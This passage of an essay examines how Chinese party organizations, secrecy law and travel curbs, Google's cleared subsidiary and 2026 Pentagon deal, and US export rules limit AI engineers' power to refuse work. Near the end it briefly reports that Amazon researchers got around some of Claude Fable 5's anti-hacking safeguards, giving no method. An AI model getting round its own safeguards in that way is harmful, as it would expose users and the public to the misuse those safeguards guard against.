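The party constitution requires party organizations in private firms to carry out party policy, supervise the firm's compliance with the law, protect workers' rights and help the business develop. Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, points out that the party also has unstated aims, such as limiting the challenge that internet companies pose to its propaganda.

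Ma found that local officials have seldom punished firms that had three or more party members but no party organization. Firms with fewer than three are exempt in principle, but officials may still press the more important ones to form a joint branch. In Dezhou, a city in Shandong province, six members from five internet companies formed one in 2020.

The law does not let a party organization in a private company hire or promote anyone. Its influence on staffing comes from people who hold both party and company posts. CVTE, an electronics maker in Guangzhou, has a seven-member party committee. The human resources manager sits on it as the member in charge of organization, the head of risk control handles party discipline, and another member chairs the labor union. The company's party members elect the secretary, who is also CVTE's chief strategic resources officer. Neither the chief executive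 nor any director belongs to the committee.

Party committees in state-owned companies have much greater formal power. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, which draws on official documents and interviews, describes how the party came to dominate decisions and appointments there. The state can also gain influence over a private company by buying shares. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

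| | Party organization in a private company | Party organization in a state company | State shareholder in a private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leader or representative | Usually party members on the staff | Higher party authorities | The state investor |
| Role in major business decisions | No formal vote | Considers them before the board decides | Votes through its shares or its director |
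| Role in appointments | Informal, through managers who hold party posts | Formal and often decisive | Depends on the shareholder agreement |

### How many companies have one

The party had about 101.29 million members and 5.43 million local organizations at the end of 2025, according to eHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). That announcement does not include the share of private companies with party organizations, for which the best figures are older. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* used an official survey of 3,973 private firms, in which 48.3 percent had party organizations in 2018, up from 35.6 percent in 2012. Among the 500 largest private firms, the share was 92.4 percent.

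The party's Organization Department reported a much higher figure for 2017, 73 percent of private firms. MacroPolo considers the survey more consistent. Part of the gap may come from joint branches, which let officials count several small firms as covered by a single branch.

Of the firms without a party organization, 84 percent said they employed too few party members to form one. Membership varies widely among technology companies. About 1,700 of CVTE's 6,000 employees (28 percent) belong to the party, compared with 1,331 of 30,000 (about 4 percent) at NetEase, an internet company known for its games. NetEase has still had a party committee since 2013, with 22 branches under it. ByteDance, a leading AI developer, also has a committee, whose secretary in 2018 was the company's editor-in-chief.

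Even a small AI laboratory could reach the threshold. DeepSeek had about 130 employees in spring 2025. At NetEase's membership rate, about six of them would have been party members.

### Control, favors or ceremony

Some scholars see party organizations mainly as instruments of control. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson) describes a huge effort from 2021 to restore the party's political authority over the economy. *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."* (Blanchette, 2020) treats party organizations in private firms as part of a new kind of state capitalism. According to MERICS's *Party-state capitalism under Xi*, Beijing is unlikely to nationalize firms such as Alibaba, but tolerates their dominance only if they actively align themselves with party politics.

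Party control is easiest to see in what companies publish. During the party congresses of 2017 and 2022, NetEase set up a team to check that its news matched the party's line. Under the party committee's guidance, the team made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. But the company's director of public affairs told interviewers that the party organization had no influence on commercial decisions. Both could be true, because a committee can police news without choosing which games to develop.

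Other scholars emphasize that companies gain from party organizations, which give them access to local officials who control permits and can help with loans. Ma accepts that firms benefit but argues that the party benefits more, because party institutions start, change and end the process. The political scientist Daniel Koss found that most private entrepreneurs in one prefecture of Hebei province were highly critical of setting up party organizations. More of them would presumably have welcomed these organizations if the benefits were generous.

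Some party organizations seem to do very little. Lion TCR, a Singapore-based biotechnology company with about 180 employees, formed a party committee when it opened a branch in Guangzhou in 2016. Its chief executive said the committee had a "symbolic function", as a way to show support for local political campaigns. None of the company's senior managers belonged to the committee.

The accounts of CVTE, NetEase and Lion TCR come from interviews with executives and party secretaries in September 2023. A company with American investors would want to play down the party's role, while one that sells products for party training, as CVTE does, would want to advertise it. The interviewers did not speak to ordinary engineers, who could have said whether party members reported on their colleagues.

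Company charters depend less on what managers choose to say. The share of listed private companies whose charters mentioned the party rose from 5 percent in 2018 to almost half by 2022. About 82 percent of the companies that changed their charters used the standard clause, which adds little to the Company Law. The other 18 percent, or about 9 percent of all listed private companies, gave the party wider powers.

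Several statistical studies have found that companies with party organizations tend to give more to charity, provide better social insurance for their workers and perform better at innovation than companies without them. The party organizations may not have caused these differences, since an owner who wants to please officials might both set up a branch and donate to charity. If party organizations do improve workers' benefits, staff may also have reasons to like them and should not be assumed to see them only as a threat.

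Different readings probably fit different companies. Large manufacturers resemble state firms more than small foreign-owned companies do. But even a ceremonial branch could help officials in a dispute over a sensitive project, because it gives them a list of members and a contact inside the company. The party can also discipline its members, as the Soviet party did after Yuri Orlov's speech. At a company like NetEase, such discipline would directly affect only about one employee in 23.

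### The State Secrets Law

The closer equivalent of a security clearance comes from the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the revised version of which took effect that May. It puts secrecy work under the party's leadership and obliges every company and citizen to protect state secrets, which can concern science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. Like the American system, it has three levels of secrecy.

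The law also divides staff in secret-related posts into core, important and ordinary personnel according to how deeply their work involves secrets, as shown in the Chinese text reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). Employers must review candidates before appointing them. Staff must show good "political quality" and conduct, complete secrecy training and sign a pledge. American adjudicators also consider allegiance, but the Chinese standard leaves more room to reject someone solely for their political views.

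People in these posts need approval before traveling abroad. After they leave the job, the law restricts their travel and new employment for a set period, as Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* explains. A regulation that took effect in September 2024 set more detailed requirements for the time before, during and after such a post, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

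China's restrictions on departing staff give engineers a stronger reason to stay and keep quiet than American rules do. An engineer who quits a classified project in China may have to wait before taking another job or moving abroad, while an engineer in a comparable American post can generally do either without waiting.

It is less clear how many people at AI companies hold secret-related posts. Government bodies and other entities that handle state secrets have the heaviest duties. Mondaq's *Message from the Revisions to the Law on Guarding State Secrets* argues that most foreign-invested companies will not count as such entities. A private Chinese company with military or police contracts could well have staff in secret-related posts. The personnel rules would seem not to cover an engineer who works only on a public chatbot, unless officials decide that the technology itself is secret.

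### Passports and travel

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state firms. In early 2025 the restrictions began to reach private AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though this was not an outright ban. Officials reportedly feared that these people might reveal sensitive information or that American companies might acquire their technology.

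In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not go abroad without approval, as summarized in NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*. According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government ordered this. An employee could probably challenge a company policy more safely than an order from a security agency.

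A year later, the dispute over Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, made officials more worried about losing technology. The US company Meta had agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies now required some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The agencies chose people for their individual importance to the country, not only for their rank, according to the story as carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters said in *China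 Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

Employers have asked some top engineers to hand in their passports, on the grounds that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that staff sometimes hear that this is company policy and sometimes that it is government guidance.

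In September Bloomberg reported that the travel limits had spread to some families. *怕都跑去美國* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that story, says the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a total ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone whose travel is restricted. A researcher may find it much harder to stay abroad after a conference if a spouse and children are still in China.

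These reports rest mostly on anonymous sources, but the government has published related rules. Under regulations in force since 15 September 2026, officials can stop citizens from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes no company staff and cites no official cases, but it reports the internet regulator's assurance that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers.

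That assurance does not cover the approvals Bloomberg described, which apply to people who have not been accused of breaking a rule. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian also warned that officials can define security offenses vaguely and adjust them easily.

China has a security reason for these limits, because a researcher who joins a foreign competitor can take along years of unpublished knowledge without copying any files. But Bloomberg suggested that the limits might also push ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. If those who leave are also the most independent, the remaining staff will be less likely to refuse what they are asked to do.

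The travel limits also show which people the government considers hard to replace. These people would be powerful members of a collective veto if they were willing to join one. The limits mainly keep them from continuing their careers in another country after refusing, but do not force them to work well, or at all.

### The 996 campaign

The best-known collective protest by Chinese technology workers was against long working hours. Many companies expected staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, a schedule known as "996". In March 2019 an anonymous programmer created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. The name was a joke that such hours would put workers in intensive care.

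Programmers used the page to list companies with long hours and to share evidence. Within weeks more than 200,000 GitHub accounts had marked it with a star, the site's equivalent of a like. Volunteers also wrote a software license that barred companies violating labor standards from using the code it covered. Several Chinese web browsers, including ones made by Tencent and Alibaba, blocked the page. Chinese officials could have blocked GitHub itself, but software companies across the country depended on it.

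Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, called the chance to work such hours a blessing, while the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, criticized compulsory overtime. In August 2021 China's highest court and its labor ministry published cases that treated 996 schedules as illegal. The video companies ByteDance and Kuaishou stopped requiring staff to work six days every other week that summer. The campaign probably helped make long hours a public issue, but the government was also cracking down on big internet companies in 2021 for its own reasons.

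The campaign let thousands of engineers confer without their employers' permission, although nearly all the largest private companies had party organizations. Those organizations had a formal duty to protect workers' rights, and Chinese labor law already limited overtime to 36 hours a month. The programmers still took their complaint to an anonymous page on an American website, which suggests that they expected little from the channels inside their companies. They also had no independent union to turn to in China, which allows no unions outside the party-led national federation.

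Refusing to build something the government wanted would be a much harder test. The 996 protesters asked companies to obey an existing law, and state media partly agreed with them. They could also take part by clicking a button, without stopping work. Soviet physicists similarly campaigned together against Lysenko's influence on biology while they continued to build bombs.

### Refusals that nobody reports

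There is no public record of Chinese AI engineers jointly refusing work, or of a party organization breaking up such a refusal. This could mean that the engineers object but are afraid to say so, that some refuse quietly and their managers give the task to someone else, or that they support the work. Many may sincerely want China to catch up with the United States.

The lack of reported refusals by engineers is weak evidence that none took place, because censorship, secrecy duties and the fear of losing a career all make a refusal less likely to become public. Suppose that engineers had refused work on 20 separate occasions. If each refusal had a 30 percent chance of reaching the press, the chance of no reports would be less than one in a thousand (0.7 to the 20th power). If each had only a 1 percent chance, it would be 82 percent (0.99 to the 20th power).

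The same gap makes it impossible to say whether party organizations and secrecy rules have neutralized a collective veto. They may have prevented refusals, or staff might not have refused anyway. Interviews with engineers who have moved abroad could help, though people who emigrate may be more critical than those who stay. The travel limits will also reduce the number of senior researchers who can safely give such interviews.

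## Google: from engineers who refused the air gap to a cleared subsidiary

Google engineers have jointly refused an assignment, which Chinese AI engineers are not publicly known to have done. In early 2018, nine engineers in the company's cloud division declined to build an air gap, a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and the company backed down for a time. Google later set up a subsidiary that hires its own cleared staff. In April 2026, Google agreed to put its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, the same day more than 600 employees asked it to refuse.

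### The Group of Nine

The feature was an air gap. Cloud companies normally store many customers' data on shared machines. An air-gapped network gives an agency its own hardware, with no link to the internet or the supplier's other systems, so an intruder cannot get in through either. Amazon and Microsoft already had the certifications to handle sensitive government data. Without those certifications and an air gap, Google was likely to lose parts of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

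Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which relied on four unnamed current and former employees, reported that the engineers did not think Google should help the government wage war. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the group the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group succeeded in reducing the feature's scope. Hölzle had also supported several engineers who threatened to resign in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, over allegations that Google had helped with government surveillance.

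Bloomberg News noted that an air gap is not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. But colleagues admired the nine engineers who refused, and their refusal helped start a much larger protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Maven, and Google let the contract expire. Staff who can be replaced may therefore still block a task if overruling them would anger many others.

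Google's managers had told staff little about Maven. Most employees outside the cloud division learned of the contract about five months after Google signed it. Diane Greene, who ran the division, then told them it was worth $9 million, although Google expected $15 million and hoped for as much as $250 million. Greene later admitted the mistake and said she hadn't corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked. Leaks had helped employees learn about the project but also gave managers a reason to tell them less.

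### A subsidiary for government work

Google never stopped working for the Pentagon. The Intercept (2019) reported that another company took over the Maven work and ran part of it on Google's basic cloud service. In November 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said the company had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and detecting faked video, and wanted more (Defense One, *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, 2019).

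By 2021 Google was preparing to bid for a new Pentagon cloud contract. Michael Brown, head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said the 2018 protest had caught managers "flat-footed", and that the company's military veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters. Carpenter (2021), in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts*, put the protest's signers at roughly 4 percent of the workforce and veterans and serving members at about 5 percent. Brown had an interest in making the protesters look marginal, and some of the veterans may have agreed with the protesters.

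In June 2022 the company created Google Public Sector, a subsidiary that serves federal, state and local governments as well as schools. It has its own board of directors, sales force, customer engineers, compliance staff and security operations. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, explained in *Introducing Google Public Sector* (2022) that the government had asked for more choice of suppliers and that other technology companies had government divisions with separate boards.

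Kurian did not mention staff dissent, and there appears to be no public evidence that Google created the subsidiary to get around it. Classified contracts require cleared people and secure buildings, so Google would have needed a unit like this even if every employee had supported the work. The subsidiary's first permanent chief executive, Karen Dahut, had led the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton's global defense business, according to Washington Technology's *Google Public Sector ‘hitting our stride’ in government market, CEO says* (2024).

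In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's new $9 billion cloud contract. In April 2024 the government authorized the company's air-gapped cloud to hold Top Secret data for the Pentagon and both Secret and Top Secret data for intelligence agencies. Palmer announced the authorization in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Washington Technology's *Google is now authorized to host classified data in the cloud* called the authorization the culmination of Google's return to defense work. It also let the subsidiary compete for classified orders under the Pentagon contract and a similar CIA one.

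### Who works behind the air gap

Google recruits for its classified work through job advertisements. ClearanceJobs' *Top Secret / SCI Clearance Jobs at Google, Inc* lists openings in Reston, Virginia, for cloud and security engineers, a program manager and a data center technician. Most require a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence and a polygraph, or eligibility to obtain them. Another Google listing on the site requires US citizenship.

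The subsidiary also has its own security operation. Google advertised for a *Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer, Public Sector* to manage clearances for all of the subsidiary's cleared staff and lead its insider-threat and counterintelligence programs. A similar advertisement, *Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer, Cleared Facilities, Public Sector*, covers guards, badges and secure connections between the subsidiary's sites and the government's classified networks.

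None of these advertisements includes a question about applicants' views on military work. Such a question is hardly necessary, since an engineer who objects to helping intelligence agencies, or to taking a polygraph for them, can apply for a different job. The Group of Nine had joined a company that mostly served consumers and businesses, and they could turn down one task and go back to their other work. An engineer in a cleared post who refused classified work would be refusing most of the job, and the employer could look for a replacement among other people who had chosen this kind of work.

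The separation may be less complete than the advertisements suggest. Kurian did not list writing the core cloud software among the subsidiary's functions, and Palmer credited Google as a whole with developing the air-gapped version, so engineers elsewhere in the company may have written much of it. If some of them declined, others did the work. Once the system existed, the wider staff could no longer block military contracts by refusing to build it.

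### How many engineers would refuse?

Surveys suggest that Google would have had little trouble finding willing engineers. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed about 160 AI professionals at US companies. About 38 percent felt positive about working with the Defense Department, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent felt negative. Only 7 percent felt extremely negative about working on the department's AI projects.

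A larger RAND study, based on 1,178 responses, found no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon over military AI (Edwards, 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). But according to CSET's comparison of the two surveys, only 1.4 percent of the people CSET contacted responded, and only 1.1 percent of those RAND contacted. People with military ties may have been more likely to answer. About half of CSET's respondents had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts, and this group tended to be more positive. Both surveys predate the disputes of 2026.

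The CSET figures can still illustrate why the way a company chooses a team matters. Suppose they held at Google, and that everyone with a negative view would refuse. If a manager picked nine engineers at random, the chance of getting no refusers would be about 8 percent (0.76 to the ninth power). But a manager who asked for volunteers would need to approach only about 24 engineers, on average, to find nine with a positive view (9 ÷ 0.38), and Google had about 80,000 full-time employees in 2018. A minority of objectors can therefore disrupt work that managers assign to ordinary teams, but has much less power over work done by volunteers.

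### The April 2026 agreement

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. By March 2026 it was supplying AI agents based on Gemini, its main AI model, to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks. The two sides were also negotiating over classified networks.

Staff objected well before Google signed. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, about 800 Google employees joined a letter in February supporting Anthropic, a rival that had refused to drop its limits on military use. More than 100 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, separately demanded that Google keep the lab's research and models out of weapons.

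On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The signers also wanted Google to disclose its current defense contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026). Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Like Szilard's 1945 petition, the letter came too late to affect a nearly final decision, though the decision-makers already knew about the objections.

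The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust the AI's safety settings at the government's request. Under the agreement, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

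### Out of Google's sight

The protesters' main argument was that on an air-gapped network, Google cannot see what people ask Gemini, what the model answers or what officials do with the answers. On its commercial services, the company can check how customers use a model and cut off those who break its rules. Without those controls, Google would have to trust the Pentagon, and its staff would have to trust both. In their letter, the protesters asked Google to reject classified work entirely, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them."

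Google replied that it supports work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models through an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), "with industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible approach (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The spokesperson added that Google remained committed to the view that AI should not do domestic mass surveillance or run autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

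This reply does not dispute that Google could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the agreement, thinks the phrase "API access" is misleading. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he guesses that Google installs servers inside the government's secure computing center, where they answer requests without sending anything back to Google. He has no inside knowledge, but his guess fits the isolation that classified networks require. Cleared Google employees who maintain such servers might learn more, but they could not lawfully tell uncleared colleagues.

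The Pentagon's better argument is that a private company should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. It also has a good security reason, based on need-to-know, to keep a supplier's staff from reading its queries. Turner accepts that Google's engineers should not see them. He had drafted a 25-page proposal for a neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, to check that people kept control over the use of force. That would have given Google some assurance without opening the network to its staff. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, asked senior policy staff to evaluate the draft, but Turner never received an assessment.

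Google can still turn down a military project when the project's purpose is obvious. On 11 February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources. Such a review requires Google to know what the customer plans to do, which it may never learn under an agreement that covers every lawful use.

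### Why the protest failed

The cleared subsidiary is only one possible reason the company gave way in 2018 but not in 2026. The table compares the two protests.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 on the day, about 1,000 a week later |
| Resignations | At least 12 | Several by October |
| What staff knew | Most of those outside the cloud division learned of it five months after signing | Many still had not heard of it a week after signing |
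| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google defended the agreement |

Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies think AI may replace engineers. She also said Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, making it harder to organize. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the letter.

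These explanations fit the fall in signatures better than the subsidiary does. A separate cleared unit could make a protest less effective, but it would not stop thousands of people elsewhere in the company from signing a letter. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Turner's account suggests the 2026 letter came together quickly, around the weekend before Google signed.

Fortune's third explanation is that Google's competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, which let Google argue that refusing would carry legal and business risks. Competition alone cannot explain the change, because Amazon and Microsoft were already eager for military work in 2018. Since then, the Pentagon had also punished a company for refusing. It labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gave Google's managers reason to fear losing more than one contract.

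The work had also changed. Building an air gap was a separate task that engineers could refuse while continuing their other work. Gemini is a general product, so when DeepMind's researchers improve it, they also improve the version the Pentagon uses. To withhold their labor from the military, they would have to stop working on Gemini altogether. The duty to adjust safety settings may still create separate tasks that someone could refuse, but Google might be able to give those to cleared staff.

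Turner thought a few people who were very hard to replace might succeed where petitions and even a hundred ordinary resignations would achieve nothing. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons. Turner organized about 250 colleagues to ask Dean to oppose any deal that crossed their red lines, and lined up several senior employees to back him. He built the plan around one person because he feared that Google could break up a larger group by offering some members retention bonuses.

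In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Some Pentagon officials then worried that Google might accept a contract and later withdraw, as it had with Maven, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes. So the 2018 protest still gave the staff some leverage eight years later, if only enough to make the Pentagon hesitate. Turner met Dean for lunch that month but does not reveal what Dean told him. He infers from the agreement's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but he cannot know this.

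By July Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Collins (2026) reported his resignation in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Biddle (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the agreement became public, then resigned in October. Her absence did not directly hold up any military work, because her job was to make electricity grids more efficient. She had more effect by speaking out. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, her case helped force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff.

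### The cleared team for Project Nimbus

Google has also planned a cleared team for a foreign government. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal documents that call for a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would receive information from the Israeli government that it could not share with the rest of Google. It would also train and hold drills with Israeli security agencies.

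Such a team could plausibly serve a security purpose. The documents mention drills tailored to specific threats, and a government may not want to share intelligence about those threats with a whole foreign company. Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Walker similarly described it as a contract for Google's public cloud, according to The Intercept (2024). The documents refer to a separate contract for classified work, and Google did not answer questions about its role in that contract.

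Unlike Google Public Sector, the Nimbus team admits only Israeli citizens, which excludes most of Google's workforce whatever their views, and it must keep what it knows secret even from Google's own executives. Those executives would have to decide whether Israel had broken the company's rules, but they expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Even if a staff protest persuaded them to withdraw, they might be unable to, because Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years and Google has little right to leave.

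### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the U.S. Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit in which senior technology executives serve part-time as advisers. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named the first four members, who all became lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Three more executives joined in June 2026, and none of the seven worked for Google. The Army has cut the time needed to commission such specialists from more than 18 months to about six months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

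The first group advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defenses against drones. Their companies sell to the military, so nearly two dozen defense analysts and other sources raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The Army replied that members must disclose their finances, stay out of matters that affect them and take no part in choosing suppliers, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

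Detachment 201 is too small to replace engineers who refuse military work, and its members advise the Army rather than build products for it. It could still affect whether engineers are willing to object. Bosworth is both an Army officer and Meta's chief technology officer, so a Meta engineer who opposes a military project may have to raise objections with managers who report to him. The Army's conflict-of-interest rules cover detachment members' finances and purchasing decisions, but not this problem.

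## Nationality rules and the foreign staff of American AI companies

Google planned a team for Project Nimbus that would admit only Israeli citizens. The United States also restricts access to sensitive technology by nationality, under two sets of rules. Clearance rules keep nearly all non-citizens away from classified information. Export rules can require a company to get a license before it shows some unclassified technology to a foreign employee. AI companies do most of their work outside the classified system, so the export rules affect far more of their staff. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the export rules to cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two AI models the company had built.

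### Clearances and deemed exports

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency with a compelling reason can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. That person may see only what the government could release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the past ten years of their life. The exception is therefore of little use to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen.

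Export law applies to foreign persons, roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. A French engineer with a green card can see the technology freely, while one on a work visa may need a license, and neither could ordinarily get a security clearance.

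Khawam and Schnabel write in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that each license application covers one person and includes a resume. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals.

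Chip makers, defense contractors and universities manage these duties with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Such plans are harder to write for AI. A chip maker can lock up its controlled files, but an unreleased AI model might produce controlled information on request, for example when an employee tests whether it can help design a chemical weapon. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that AI companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The logs would help catch thieves, but they would also record requests unrelated to theft, such as an engineer asking for help drafting a protest letter.

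### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with officials on June 12. That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to the company told the Financial Times (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)).

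Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A further reason, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), was that officials suspected a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

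Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. It also blocked its own foreign employees from using the models. The company described the order as covering all foreign nationals, but the term "foreign person" normally excludes permanent residents. Under that definition, employees with green cards could have kept their access, but it is unclear whether Anthropic made this distinction.

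Lutnick's legal authority for the order was doubtful. The Commerce Department often tells chip exporters privately that they need a license for particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Customers use Anthropic's models over the internet without receiving a copy. The department had long treated such remote access as outside export controls, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which cites three official opinions. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The remote-access objection protects Anthropic's staff less than its customers, because some employees handle a model's source code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as well as its answers.

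On June 26 Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. On June 30 Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, 2026).

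The order could have been meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk over its limits on military use, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the episode proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

But the administration said the order was unrelated to those disputes, and officials did have a specific report of a security problem. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). That makes it less likely that officials cared only about Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order.

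### An older idea, and what followed

Before the letter, some officials had floated barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. Industry objections kept the idea out of the president's June 2 executive order on AI. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff that the company had argued forcefully with the government for hiring the best people from anywhere (The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026)).

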